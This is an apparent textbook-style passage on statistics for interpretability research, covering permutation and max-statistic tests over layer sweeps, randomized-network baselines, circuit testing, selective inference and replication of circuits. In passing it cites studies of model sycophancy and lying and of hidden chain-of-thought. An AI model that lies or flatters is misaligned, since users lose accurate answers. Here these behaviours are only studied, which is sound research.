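The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct together. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) recommend grouping tests by the claim they support. Their main claim, that models behave as if they were reasoning even when nobody asks them to, rested on 16 tests. Eight were negative controls, which used easy questions that should not require reasoning. Seven tests had p-values below 0.05 before correction, and six stayed significant under both the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. The seventh was a negative control, whose p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461 under Holm. Singh and colleagues note that this does not prove that the true effect in the negative controls is zero.

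### Testing the best score in the whole sweep

Neighboring layers tend to get similar scores, so 32 layers give noise fewer than 32 separate chances. Bonferroni ignores this and is stricter than necessary. The max-statistic permutation test takes the similarity into account by repeating the entire search on data with no signal. For the film reviews it works like this:

1. Run the sweep with the real sentiment labels and record the highest accuracy, 87%.
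2. Shuffle the labels among the sentences, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Rerun the whole sweep with the shuffled labels and keep only the highest accuracy, whichever layer it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Compute p = (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of shuffled sweeps whose highest accuracy was at least 87%.

As with repeated splits, each rerun must cover the whole original search. In this study the probes were trained on other sentences, so rerunning the sweep only requires scoring their existing predictions against the shuffled labels. If the probes had been cross-validated on the same sentences, the researcher would have to retrain them after every shuffle.

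Retraining a probe on shuffled labels can take little compute if the probe uses ridge regression, because its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen a benchmark during training, uses this method. The researcher computes the matrix once per layer, and each shuffle then takes one multiplication. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression, a more common choice for probes, does not allow this shortcut.

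The 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima also gives a cutoff that applies to every layer. With 200 sentences split evenly between positive and negative, this cutoff would be about 60% accuracy if the layers' errors were independent and about 56% if they were identical. An accuracy of 87% is far above both, which shows that sentiment is readable somewhere in the model. But the 87% is still inflated by selecting the best layer, and the test does not show that layer 19 is better than layer 20.

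When the scores are noisier, chance can produce impressive results. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked for attention heads in Mistral-7B that represent how demographic groups differ in their opinions. For each of 1,024 heads, Robbani measured how far apart the activations were for pairs of groups, such as Asian Hindus and White Mormons, and correlated these distances with how differently the groups had answered real surveys. Robbani did this separately for six kinds of group, such as age combined with political party, and then shuffled the group labels 2,000 times. The correlation that the best head reached or exceeded in 5% of the shuffles ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the kind of group. A search this large can therefore find a head with a correlation of 0.4, which would look interesting in a paper, from noise alone.

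The best heads on the real data had correlations of 0.49 to 0.74, above the cutoff from the shuffled data for all six kinds of group. The largest p-value was 0.0155, for race combined with religion. The test corrects for searching 1,024 heads but not for testing six kinds of group. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, the result for race combined with religion is no longer significant, because p-values must be below 0.0083. It remains significant with Holm's correction, because the other five p-values are small enough that the largest only has to be below 0.05. The effect is still much smaller than the search made it look. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and measured it on another, the correlation for race combined with religion was only 0.21 to 0.32.

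### Why separate tests for each layer are not enough

A researcher can also run a permutation test at each layer, comparing the layer's score only with shuffled scores from that same layer, and then report the best layer. This doesn't correct for the search, because each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. Jalal-Kamali did this with probes that predict whether Llama-3.3-70B will ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The probes covered every fourth layer, 20 in all, with 200 shuffles per layer. The best probe had an accuracy of 0.866, where chance is 0.5.

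With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, but Bonferroni over 20 layers requires 0.0025, so no layer could have passed, however strong its signal. Holm fails for the same reason. Benjamini-Hochberg would accept at least 16 layers, since the real score beat all 200 shuffles at each of them. The information is almost certainly present in these layers. A max-statistic test would confirm this without more computation if each shuffle had used the same order of labels at every layer, because the researcher could take the highest score across layers from each shuffle.

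Jalal-Kamali also tested causation by removing one direction from the activations. This reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction left the numbers at 19 and 23. The random control is useful, but Jalal-Kamali tested only one random direction in each half, and the control is easy to beat because a random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions usually captures very little of the variation in the activations.

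### When shuffling is invalid

A permutation test assumes that, if there is no effect, every shuffled version of the data is as likely as the real one. Grouped data break this assumption, so the labels of sentences from the same review have to move together.

In Robbani's causal experiment, the significance of the effects depended on whether the test treated results from the same pair of groups as independent. For each kind of group, Robbani took 12 pairs of groups and 20 survey questions, patched the heads of one layer with activations from the other group's prompt, and measured whether the model's answers moved toward that group's real answers. If patching has no effect, each movement is as likely to be positive as negative compared with a control, so the test flips signs at random instead of shuffling labels. When Robbani flipped the signs of the 240 results independently and corrected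 for the search over 32 layers, four of the six kinds of group had a significant effect. When the signs of all 20 results for a pair were flipped together, none did, and the smallest p-value was 0.066.

That smallest p-value was for race combined with political ideology, at layer 11. Robbani had singled out layer 11 in the analysis of attention heads before running the sweep. Tested at that layer alone, the effect had a p-value of 0.002, which survives a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests of this kind that Robbani ran. Choosing the layer in advance removed the need to correct for the other 31 layers. *Excess Separability* also avoids correcting across layers, by fixing a single statistic before the analysis.

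Shuffling components freely across layers can make an overlap look more significant than it is. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests whether the heads that matter most for sycophancy also matter most for lying. In Qwen3-8B, 25 of the top 34 heads were the same for both, while random selection from all 1,152 heads would give an overlap of about one. But if the important heads for both tasks tend to be in the same few layers, chance alone would produce a larger overlap. The paper's test therefore shuffled heads only within their own layers. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way (p < 0.0001).

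Shuffling the labels also breaks relationships other than the one a researcher wants to test. If the positive reviews are longer than the negative ones, shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as with sentiment. A significant result could then mean that the probe is detecting length. Shuffling labels only among reviews of similar length would rule this out.

### Twelve ways of finding visual heads

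Some models process images as well as text, and researchers have looked for the attention heads that such models use to find the relevant part of a picture. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how much the answer depends on the search. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct by how much attention each paid to the correct region of an image, and varied three choices:

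- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or described an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the model's answer.
- The images were comic panels or photographs.

This gave 12 combinations, and Kadir and Sonntag kept the top 100 heads from each, about 9% of the model's heads. Changing the type of image left a median of 84 of the 100 heads the same, while changing the question left 55 and changing where they measured attention left 49. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. A ranking can therefore be very stable across random splits of the data and still depend on a choice that a paper barely mentions.

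Kadir and Sonntag then ran two causal tests on each set, using new images. To test necessity, they stopped the heads from attending to the image, measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and subtracted the corresponding drop for an unrelated image. To test steering, they forced the heads to attend to one cell of a four-image grid. The score was the probability of the correct answer when steering toward its cell, minus its probability when steering toward a wrong cell.

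The 12 sets differed in their necessity scores. All four sets found from the words of the question scored higher than all 20 of their layer-matched random sets, as did three of the four found from the model's answer, but none of the four found from the last token did. The two highest scores, 0.116 and 0.126, came from object descriptions and attention from the words of the question, while random sets averaged about zero.

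No set steered better than its layer-matched controls. The set with the highest necessity score had a steering score of 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a study that used a single random set could have found its selected heads much better or much worse than random. Kadir and Sonntag note that two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random set. Kadir and Sonntag tested steering at the very high strength used in earlier work, and a small trial at a lower strength suggested that some of the selected sets might do better than random ones at that setting.

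The number of draws limited what the necessity test could establish. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is just below 0.05, but with 12 sets to test, Holm requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Even a set that beats its controls by an enormous margin cannot pass. For m tests, the number of draws needed to make passing possible is

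B ≥ m/0.05 − 1.

This comes to 239 controls for 12 tests and 639 for 32 layers. For the 524,288 neurons of the imaginary model it would be more than ten million, which is another reason to use a single max-statistic test for large searches. Kadir and Sonntag reran their two strongest sets with 250 controls each. Both sets beat all 250, by more than 17 standard deviations, and had a corrected p-value of 0.048. The five other sets that beat all 20 of their controls may also be necessary, but 20 controls are too few to show this after correction.

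They also checked whether their necessity score simply reflected general damage. Sets of heads chosen to cause as much disruption as possible, including one with 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025. The effect also remained when they matched the random sets on how much the heads attended to images. Matching on a property is useful when that property offers a rival explanation, here that any head attending heavily to the image would be necessary.

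A low p-value can accompany a negligible effect. In a further necessity test with 100 random sets per comparison, one of the last-token sets scored only 0.001 out of a possible 0.716, but it beat every control because the random sets' scores were tightly clustered around zero. Its p-value was 0.010, the same as that of the best set in the test, which scored 0.381.

### Randomized networks as a comparison

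Controls that use random components or shuffled labels cannot show whether a result depends on what the model learned in training. With enough sentences, even the probe on the untrained BERT model described earlier would pass a shuffled-label test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with networks that have the same architecture but random weights. The researcher applies the entire method to each random network, records its score, and computes p = (k + 1)/(B + 1) as before, where k is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The paper tests this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

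Probes for sentiment in film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the random networks, although the later layers seemed to be starting to do better. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from each word's identity, and random layers preserve it.

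The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. This time the random copies kept the trained embedding layer, and only the later layers had random weights. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random copies. The model does learn something about geography in the layers after the embedding, but if it had been compared only with guessing, much of what was already in the embeddings would have been attributed to those layers.

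Randomizing every weight in the network tests whether training contributed anything. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights tests whether training the later layers contributed anything. A partly trained copy could show when in training the information appeared.

A layer sweep on randomized networks needs the same correction as any other layer sweep. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, which is too large to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers. A max-statistic test would solve this by comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one.

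### Testing whole circuits

Calling a set of components a circuit is a stronger claim than listing important heads, because a circuit is supposed to carry out the behavior by itself. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) was an early attempt to test this claim statistically. It examined six published circuits, two built into small artificial models and four discovered in trained transformers. One of the discovered circuits completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a year after 73.

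They asked whether a circuit meets three ideals:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better than the other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. To find out how little an unnecessary connection matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. They used Bonferroni to correct for the number of connections tested.

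The two artificial circuits passed all three tests. Of the four discovered circuits, the one for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, one for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test, and the other two passed none. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data don't provide enough evidence of a flaw. This makes it easier to pass with few prompts. With enough prompts, almost any circuit found in a real model would probably fail, since it is unlikely to match the model exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance in the equivalence test.

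They also proposed a more flexible test, which a circuit passes only if it is shown to be more faithful to the model than a chosen share of random circuits. The discovered circuits were far from random by this kind of comparison, even those that failed all three ideal tests. The strength of this evidence depends on which random circuits are used. A random circuit with no path from the relevant words to the output will perform terribly, so it is easy to beat. Random circuits of the same size that do connect the words to the output are a harder comparison, although even a circuit that beats all of them may not be the only one that works.

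## Using selective inference when data cannot be held out

Holding data out is difficult when a study has only a few dozen handmade prompts or concerns a rare behavior, and someone judging a published layer sweep may have only a table of scores. Selective inference is a family of tests and confidence intervals for these situations, with guarantees that hold even when researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it.

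### Comparing the winner with other possible winners

The main technique is to condition on the selection. The researcher asks how surprising the result is compared only with results that would have led to the same choice. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews this technique and several alternatives.

Suppose a researcher has 40 prompts on which a model shows a rare behavior, and patches each of 32 layers on every prompt. Dividing each layer's average effect by its standard error gives a z-score. Layer 19 has the highest z-score, 3.0. Assume for now that the errors are normal, have known variance and are independent across layers.

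If the researcher had named layer 19 in advance, the one-sided p-value would be the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds 3.0, which is 0.0013. But the researcher is testing layer 19 only because it beat the other 31 layers. If the runner-up scored 2.6, layer 19 needed more than 2.6 to win, so the fair comparison is with draws above 2.6:

conditional p = P(Z > 3.0) / P(Z > 2.6) = 0.00135 / 0.00466 = 0.29.

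A score of 3.0 is unremarkable for a layer that had to score at least 2.6 to be tested. If the runner-up had scored only 1.5, the denominator would be 0.0668 and the conditional p-value would be 0.020.

The calculation divides the smallest p-value in the sweep by the second smallest. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, proves that this ratio is a valid p-value for most common tests, including permutation tests, as long as the p-values are independent.

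A Bonferroni correction gives 0.043 in both cases, because it multiplies 0.0013 by 32 and ignores the other scores. It therefore detects an effect in both cases, while the conditional test detects one only when the runner-up is far behind. The conditional test tests whether layer 19 has an effect, using only the part of that layer's score that the selection does not already explain. That part is very small when the runner-up is close, even though two high scores are more evidence than one of an effect somewhere in the model.

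The conditional test is not generally more powerful than Bonferroni. As Sood points out, if the other 31 layers are pure noise, the smallest of their p-values averages 1/32, so the winner's p-value has to be below roughly 0.05/32, which is the Bonferroni cutoff. The conditional test did better in the second case because the runner-up, at 1.5 with a p-value of 0.067, was weaker than the best of 31 noise layers usually is. Noise layers produce a runner-up this weak about 12% of the time. It is more common when most layers have true effects below zero, meaning that patching them pushes the output in the wrong direction.

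### Which guarantee a localization claim needs

The two corrections also give different guarantees. Bonferroni intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, averaged over whichever layer is selected. Conditional intervals contain it 95% of the time among the studies that select layer 19, and the same holds for every other layer.

Neufeld and colleagues simulated a search in which one candidate had a true effect of 4 standard errors and the rest had none. Bonferroni intervals designed to be right 90% of the time contained the winner's true effect in 98.3% of all simulations, but in only 81.1% of those where the wrong candidate won. Uncorrected intervals never contained it when the wrong candidate won.

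*Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (Hoff and Tokdar, 2025) illustrates the choice between a conditional guarantee and an average one with a county that uses test scores to identify its worst school. The superintendent may care only that such judgments are usually right, but staff at the selected school will want to know how reliable the judgment is when their school is the one selected. Researchers who name layer 19 in a paper are making a claim about that layer, which favors the conditional guarantee. A researcher comparing search methods might be satisfied with the average guarantee.

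### Testing whether the winner is really the best

Neither correction shows that layer 19 matters more than the other layers. Testing this is called rank verification. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) proves that it is valid to compare the winner with the runner-up in an ordinary two-sided test, without correcting for the number of candidates.

Testing whether the top-scoring of 32 layers is really the best requires no correction for the number of layers. The top layer has to beat every other layer, and its comparison with the runner-up gives the largest p-value, so if that comparison is significant, they all are. The only adjustment needed is for using the data to decide which layer to subtract from which. The difference between first and second place is always positive, so the one-sided p-value has to be doubled, which the two-sided test already does.

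Hung and Fithian apply the procedure to a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. If the two were tied, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.006, so the poll establishes that Trump led the whole field. A researcher can then compare second place with third, and continue down the list until a difference is not significant. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) discusses the same procedure for algorithms ranked by how many data sets they win on.

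In the layer sweep, the difference between two independent z-scores has a standard error of √2, or 1.41. A lead of 0.4 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.78, and a lead of 1.5 gives 0.29. Layer 19 would need a lead of about 2.8 to be significantly better than the runner-up. So when the runner-up's z-score is 1.5, a paper could confidently report that layer 19 has an effect, but not that it has the largest effect.

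Ties are common when a score is the number of correct answers out of 200. Sood shows that Hung and Fithian's procedure can produce too many false positives when ties for first place are possible, and gives a version that handles ties properly. Sood also refutes their claim that the threshold can be loosened slightly when there are few candidates. The basic test for normally distributed scores is unaffected.

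### When layers share their errors

Scores from the same prompts are not independent. In 2016, Jason Lee, Dennis Sun, Yuekai Sun and Jonathan Taylor published a method that made conditioning practical for correlated data. It works for normal estimates with a known covariance matrix and any selection rule that can be written as a list of linear inequalities. "Layer 19 has the highest score" is such a rule, because it means that layer 19's score minus each other layer's score is at least zero. They applied the method to the lasso, a form of linear regression that keeps only some of its predictors. Researchers use similar penalized probes to pick out a few neurons.

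The method separates the data into the score being tested and a remainder that is independent of it. With the remainder held fixed, each inequality becomes a limit on the score. The method then computes the p-value from a normal distribution truncated at those limits.

Suppose every pair of layers has an error correlation of ρ. The remainder for the runner-up is z₂ − ρz₁, where z₁ is the winner's score and z₂ the runner-up's. With that fixed, layer 19 wins whenever its score is above

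cutoff = (z₂ − ρz₁) / (1 − ρ).

If ρ is zero, the cutoff is the runner-up's score, as before. If ρ is 0.7, as between layers 19 and 20 in the film-review study, a runner-up score of 2.6 gives a cutoff of 1.67. Errors shared by both layers do not affect their ranking, so layer 19 would have won over a much wider range of scores, and the selection explains less of its result.

| Test | Runner-up at 2.6, independent | Runner-up at 2.6, ρ = 0.7 | Runner-up at 1.5, independent | Runner-up at 1.5, ρ = 0.7 |
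|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19 has an effect (conditional) | 0.29 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.0014 |
| Layer 19 beats the runner-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.053 |

The correlation also makes differences between layers less noisy, which helps with ranking. Still, even the larger lead just misses the 5% level.

### Splitting a score by adding noise

Data thinning makes it possible to hold data out when there is only one number per component. Let Y be a layer's measured effect, normally distributed around the true effect μ with known standard error σ. The researcher draws a random number w from a standard normal distribution, chooses a fraction f between 0 and 1, and computes two noisier copies of Y:

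selection copy = Y + √((1 − f)/f) × σ × w

inference copy = Y − √(f/(1 − f)) × σ × w.

Both copies have mean μ. Their covariance is the variance of Y, σ², minus the product of the two noise terms, also σ², so it is zero. Since the copies are jointly normal, they are therefore independent. The researcher makes both copies for every layer, picks the layer whose selection copy is highest, and applies an ordinary test or confidence interval to that layer's inference copy.

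The selection copy has variance σ²/f and the inference copy has variance σ²/(1 − f), so f is the share of the information used for selection. With f at one half, each copy has a standard error 1.41 times the original. Dividing the prompts into halves increases the standard error by the same factor, but thinning also works on a published table of layer scores and standard errors, where there are no prompts to divide.

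If the layers' errors are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations. A wrong value of σ also leaves the two copies dependent, which brings back some of the circularity. Neufeld and colleagues note that a single right-or-wrong answer cannot be thinned, so for probe accuracy the researcher has to add the noise to the averages. A different draw of w may change which layer is selected, so the researcher should fix the random seed beforehand.

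Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, describe a similar method for papers that report only p-values. In the default version, the analyst makes two copies of each p-value's square root and multiplies one, chosen by coin toss, by a random number between 0 and 1. If the original p-value was uniform, as it should be when there is no effect, the two results are independent and also uniform. The analyst uses one for selection and the other for inference. For layer 19, the square root of 0.0013 is about 0.036, so if the layer is still selected, its new p-value is at most about 0.036. The default version requires independent p-values, but Perry and Witten extend the method to dependent ones.

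A reader who has only a published p-value can still roughly correct it. If researchers would have published the result only with a p-value below 0.05, a published p-value from a null effect is spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and dividing it by 0.05 makes it valid again. Sood recommends this correction to readers in general. With it, a published p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.2, and a published p-value must be 0.0025 or lower to be significant at the 5% level.

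### Intervals and shrinkage for the winner's effect

A significant p-value does not measure how large the effect is. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey studied how to estimate effect sizes for policy programs chosen because they did best in a trial. Their confidence interval contains all the effect sizes that the conditional test would not reject.

For layer 19, which scored 3.0, the 95% lower bound on the true effect is 0.7 standard errors if errors are independent and the runner-up scored 1.5. If the runner-up scored 2.6, the bound drops to −4.6, which is very loose for a layer with that score. The Bonferroni bound is 0.05 in both cases. Hoff and Tokdar prove that, for independent normal scores, any interval that keeps its promised coverage whichever candidate wins must have infinite average width. This happens because near-ties produce very long intervals and occur often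 enough to make the average infinite.

Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method gives up some of the conditional guarantee to avoid this. It reserves part of the allowed error, called β, for a simultaneous correction like Bonferroni's, and uses the rest for a conditional test. In Sood's version for independent p-values, with a total error rate of α and n candidates, the winner is significant when

p₁ ≤ r × p₂ + (1 − r) × βₙ, where r = (α − β)/(1 − β) and βₙ = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/n).

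With α at 0.05 and β at 0.005, the cutoff for layer 19 is 0.0032 when the runner-up is at 1.5 and 0.00036 when it is at 2.6. The p-value of 0.0013 is below only the first cutoff. Sood finds that the hybrid test is always at least as powerful as running the two tests separately and dividing the error rate between them, but the gain in power was never appreciable in simulations.

Adding randomness to the selection seems to work better. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose winners at random, giving each candidate a probability that rises exponentially with its score. Because the analyst sets the selection rule, the chance of each selection is known exactly, and the test can correct for it while using all the data. In a simulated example, intervals from the standard conditional method were about six times as long as theirs (496%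 longer). Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to theirs but selected noticeably worse candidates.

Shrinkage takes a different approach and pulls every estimate toward zero, by more when the estimate is noisy. Suppose the true effects of the 32 layers are spread around zero with variance τ, and each estimate has sampling variance σ². The best guess for a layer is then

shrunken estimate = τ/(τ + σ²) × measured effect.

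The spread of the measured effects gives an estimate of τ. If the z-scores have a variance of 2, sampling noise accounts for 1 and τ is about 1, so the top score of 3.0 shrinks to 1.5. This may be too much shrinkage for a layer that really is exceptional. The method that Mudd and colleagues developed for product experiments replaces τ with (measured effect² + τ)/4, which shrinks large effects less. The score of 3.0 then becomes 2.1, while a score of 1.5 becomes 0.7.

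Some statisticians argue that shrinkage estimates need no further correction for selection. According to Mudd and colleagues, this holds when a company tests many different product changes whose effects come from a common distribution, even if the analyst then looks only at the winners. It fails if the company tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests. Similarly, shrinkage could correct for a search across layers but not for a search across prompt formats for one layer. Even across layers, the assumption of a common distribution is doubtful if middle layers tend to have larger effects than early ones. And when all the standard errors are equal, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help identify the best layer.

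### Tests for saliency and attention maps

Researchers have applied selective inference to neural networks mainly to test which parts of an input a network relies on. A saliency map scores each part of an input by its contribution to the network's output. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) introduces a test for these maps in image networks. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) notes that held-out data cannot solve the problem here because the map explains one particular input. It introduces a test for networks that process EEG recordings as graphs of sensors and time segments.

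Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, tested the regions that an image transformer attends to. They treat an image as a true picture plus normally distributed noise, and ask whether the average brightness inside the attended region differs from the average outside it. An ordinary test is biased because the same noisy pixels determined where the model attended. The selective test works as follows:

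1. Run the image through the model and mark the pixels whose attention is above a threshold.
2. Vary the difference in brightness between the marked region and the rest, keeping everything independent of that difference fixed.
3. Run the model on many of these altered images and record which values of the difference leave the marked region exactly the same.
4. Compute the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those values.

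On images of pure noise, the ordinary test and a permutation test both gave too many false positives. The selective test and a Bonferroni correction did not, and the selective test was much better at detecting real differences. For a brain scan without a tumor, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective one was 0.801. For a scan with a tumor, both p-values were 0.000.

A significant result in these tests means that the attended pixels are brighter or darker than the others. It doesn't show that the attended pixels caused the model's answer, and it isn't evidence about which layer or head produced the attention map.

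Selective tests for attention heads or circuits do not seem to be established practice. For heads, though, the correlated version of the conditional test should apply almost unchanged. Average patching effects over enough prompts are roughly normal, the same prompts give an estimate of their covariance, and picking the head with the largest average is a linear rule.

### Obstacles and the cost of new prompts

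Selective inference is much harder for circuits. A typical discovery method removes connections one at a time, checks faithfulness after each removal and stops at a threshold. To condition on the result, a researcher would have to work out which other data sets would have led to the same circuit. Neufeld and colleagues note that each new selection rule generally needs its own derivation, and that the rule has to be written down first. A researcher who looked at some plots, changed the token position and dropped a few layers has no rule to condition on. Data thinning and ordinary splitting avoid this difficulty because they allow any kind of exploration on the selection data.

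The covariance is also unknown in practice, and the conditional test can be sensitive to it. With layer 19 at 3.0 and the runner-up at 2.6, the conditional p-value is 0.059 if the correlation is 0.6 and 0.0085 if it is 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.7, an estimate from 40 prompts has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily come out near 0.6 or 0.8. The normal approximation is also weakest in small samples, so selective inference is least reliable in small studies, where it is most needed because there is too little data to hold some out.

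Collecting new prompts is often a better use of the researcher's time. With independent errors and a runner-up at 1.5, the conditional lower bound is 2.3 standard errors below layer 19's score. Patching layer 19 alone on about 20 new prompts would give a bound equally close to its estimate, without assuming anything about how the layers' errors are related. With the runner-up at 2.6, the conditional bound is so loose that two new prompts would in principle match it. If the behavior is so rare that finding even 20 more examples would take months, the conditional analysis is worth doing, preferably with some randomness in the selection.

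Researchers can still use the original prompts as evidence after they collect new ones. Sood combined the p-values from 92 pairs of original and replication studies in psychology, correcting the original p-values for the possibility that only significant results were published. The combined test found 47 significant effects, compared with 34 using the replications alone.

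## Replicating a localization on new prompts, templates and models

Testing layer 19 on new sentences shows whether its accuracy was partly luck, but leaves the study's other conditions unchanged. A researcher can also change the wording of the prompts, the training run that produced the model, the model itself or the people doing the work, and each change can expose a different error.

| What changes | Error it can expose | In the film-review study |
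|---|---|---|
| The sample, from the same source or prompt generator | Selection optimism and chance winners among near-tied components | 200 more sentences from the same website |
| The wording | Dependence on a template, phrase or format | The same opinions, rewritten |
| The training run | A location that depends on the starting weights or the order of the training data | The same architecture, trained again from another seed |
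| The model | Dependence on one architecture or training set | A model from another company |
| The team | Coding errors and choices that the paper left out | Another group writes its own code |

A later row does not cover the earlier ones. Running the original templates through a new model, for instance, does not test the wording.

A random split of one template set tests only the first row. If a generator fills ten templates with different names and objects, both halves will contain all ten templates. A head that responds to the phrase "gave an apple to" will look equally good in both. Kadir and Sonntag's rankings of visual heads could therefore agree almost perfectly between random halves and still change a great deal with the type of question. A grouped split that keeps each template in one half tests new wording, but only within the range of templates the researcher thought of.

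### Measuring the overlap between circuits

Studies that rediscover a circuit usually compare the two versions with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit.

J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, two scoring methods found circuits of six and nine connections for the same task in the same model. The circuits shared one connection, so together they contained 6 + 9 − 1 = 14 distinct connections, and J was 1/14, or about 0.07.

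Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have a J of only 80/120, or 0.67, and they must share 89 to reach 0.8. J also depends on the circuits' sizes. A circuit of 50 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 has a J of only 0.5 with it, and larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 5% of a model's connections have an expected J of about 0.03, while two selections of 30% have about 0.18.

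### How much circuits change under resampling

Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap versions of each data set and reran circuit discovery on each. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were naming the person who receives an object, completing a year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new data sets from a generator. They measured circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

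Their averages are not quite comparable, because they did not paraphrase the verb task, on which the Llama circuits' outputs differed from the full model's about three quarters of the time. The last two columns below exclude that task from all three rows.

| What changed | Mean J | Circuit error | Mean J without the verb task | Error without the verb task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
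| New data set | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

In the original averages, errors seem much lower on paraphrased prompts than on new data sets, but the difference almost disappears when the two are compared on the same tasks.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. Their comparison of bootstrap samples with new data is weak evidence for this, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Bootstrapping alone should therefore not produce so much less overlap than new data. The conditions probably also differed in another way, such as the number or source of the prompts.

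Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the year task. These circuits shared only three connections (J = 0.086) but had similar errors (0.19 and 0.20). The circuits of six and nine connections mentioned above both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so their lack of overlap may only mean that neither was a good circuit.

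When the team varied many settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Of those 464, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common appeared in 92%. Publishing these frequencies would give readers more information than publishing a single circuit.

### A better scoring method, and a problem it does not solve

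Some of this instability comes from the scoring method. Most of the circuits above came from EAP-IG, a common gradient approximation to activation patching. It changes the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and records the gradient at each step, meaning how strongly the output responds to an activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant called CEAP that weights the gradients differently:

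EAP-IG score = total change in the activation × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over the steps of (change in the activation during the step × gradient at that step).

Suppose an activation rises by 1 during the first of two steps and then stays constant, and the gradient is 2 at the first step and 0 at the second. CEAP gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, the change in output that the activation produced. EAP-IG gives 1 × 1 = 1, because it averages in the gradient from the step in which the activation did not change. Wu and colleagues prove that when contributions simply add up, CEAP ranks them by their true patching effects, and that EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

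For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared all six pairs of the resulting circuits. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models, the circuits found with CEAP overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful. They analyzed each template separately, so their overlaps are not comparable with the averages in the table.

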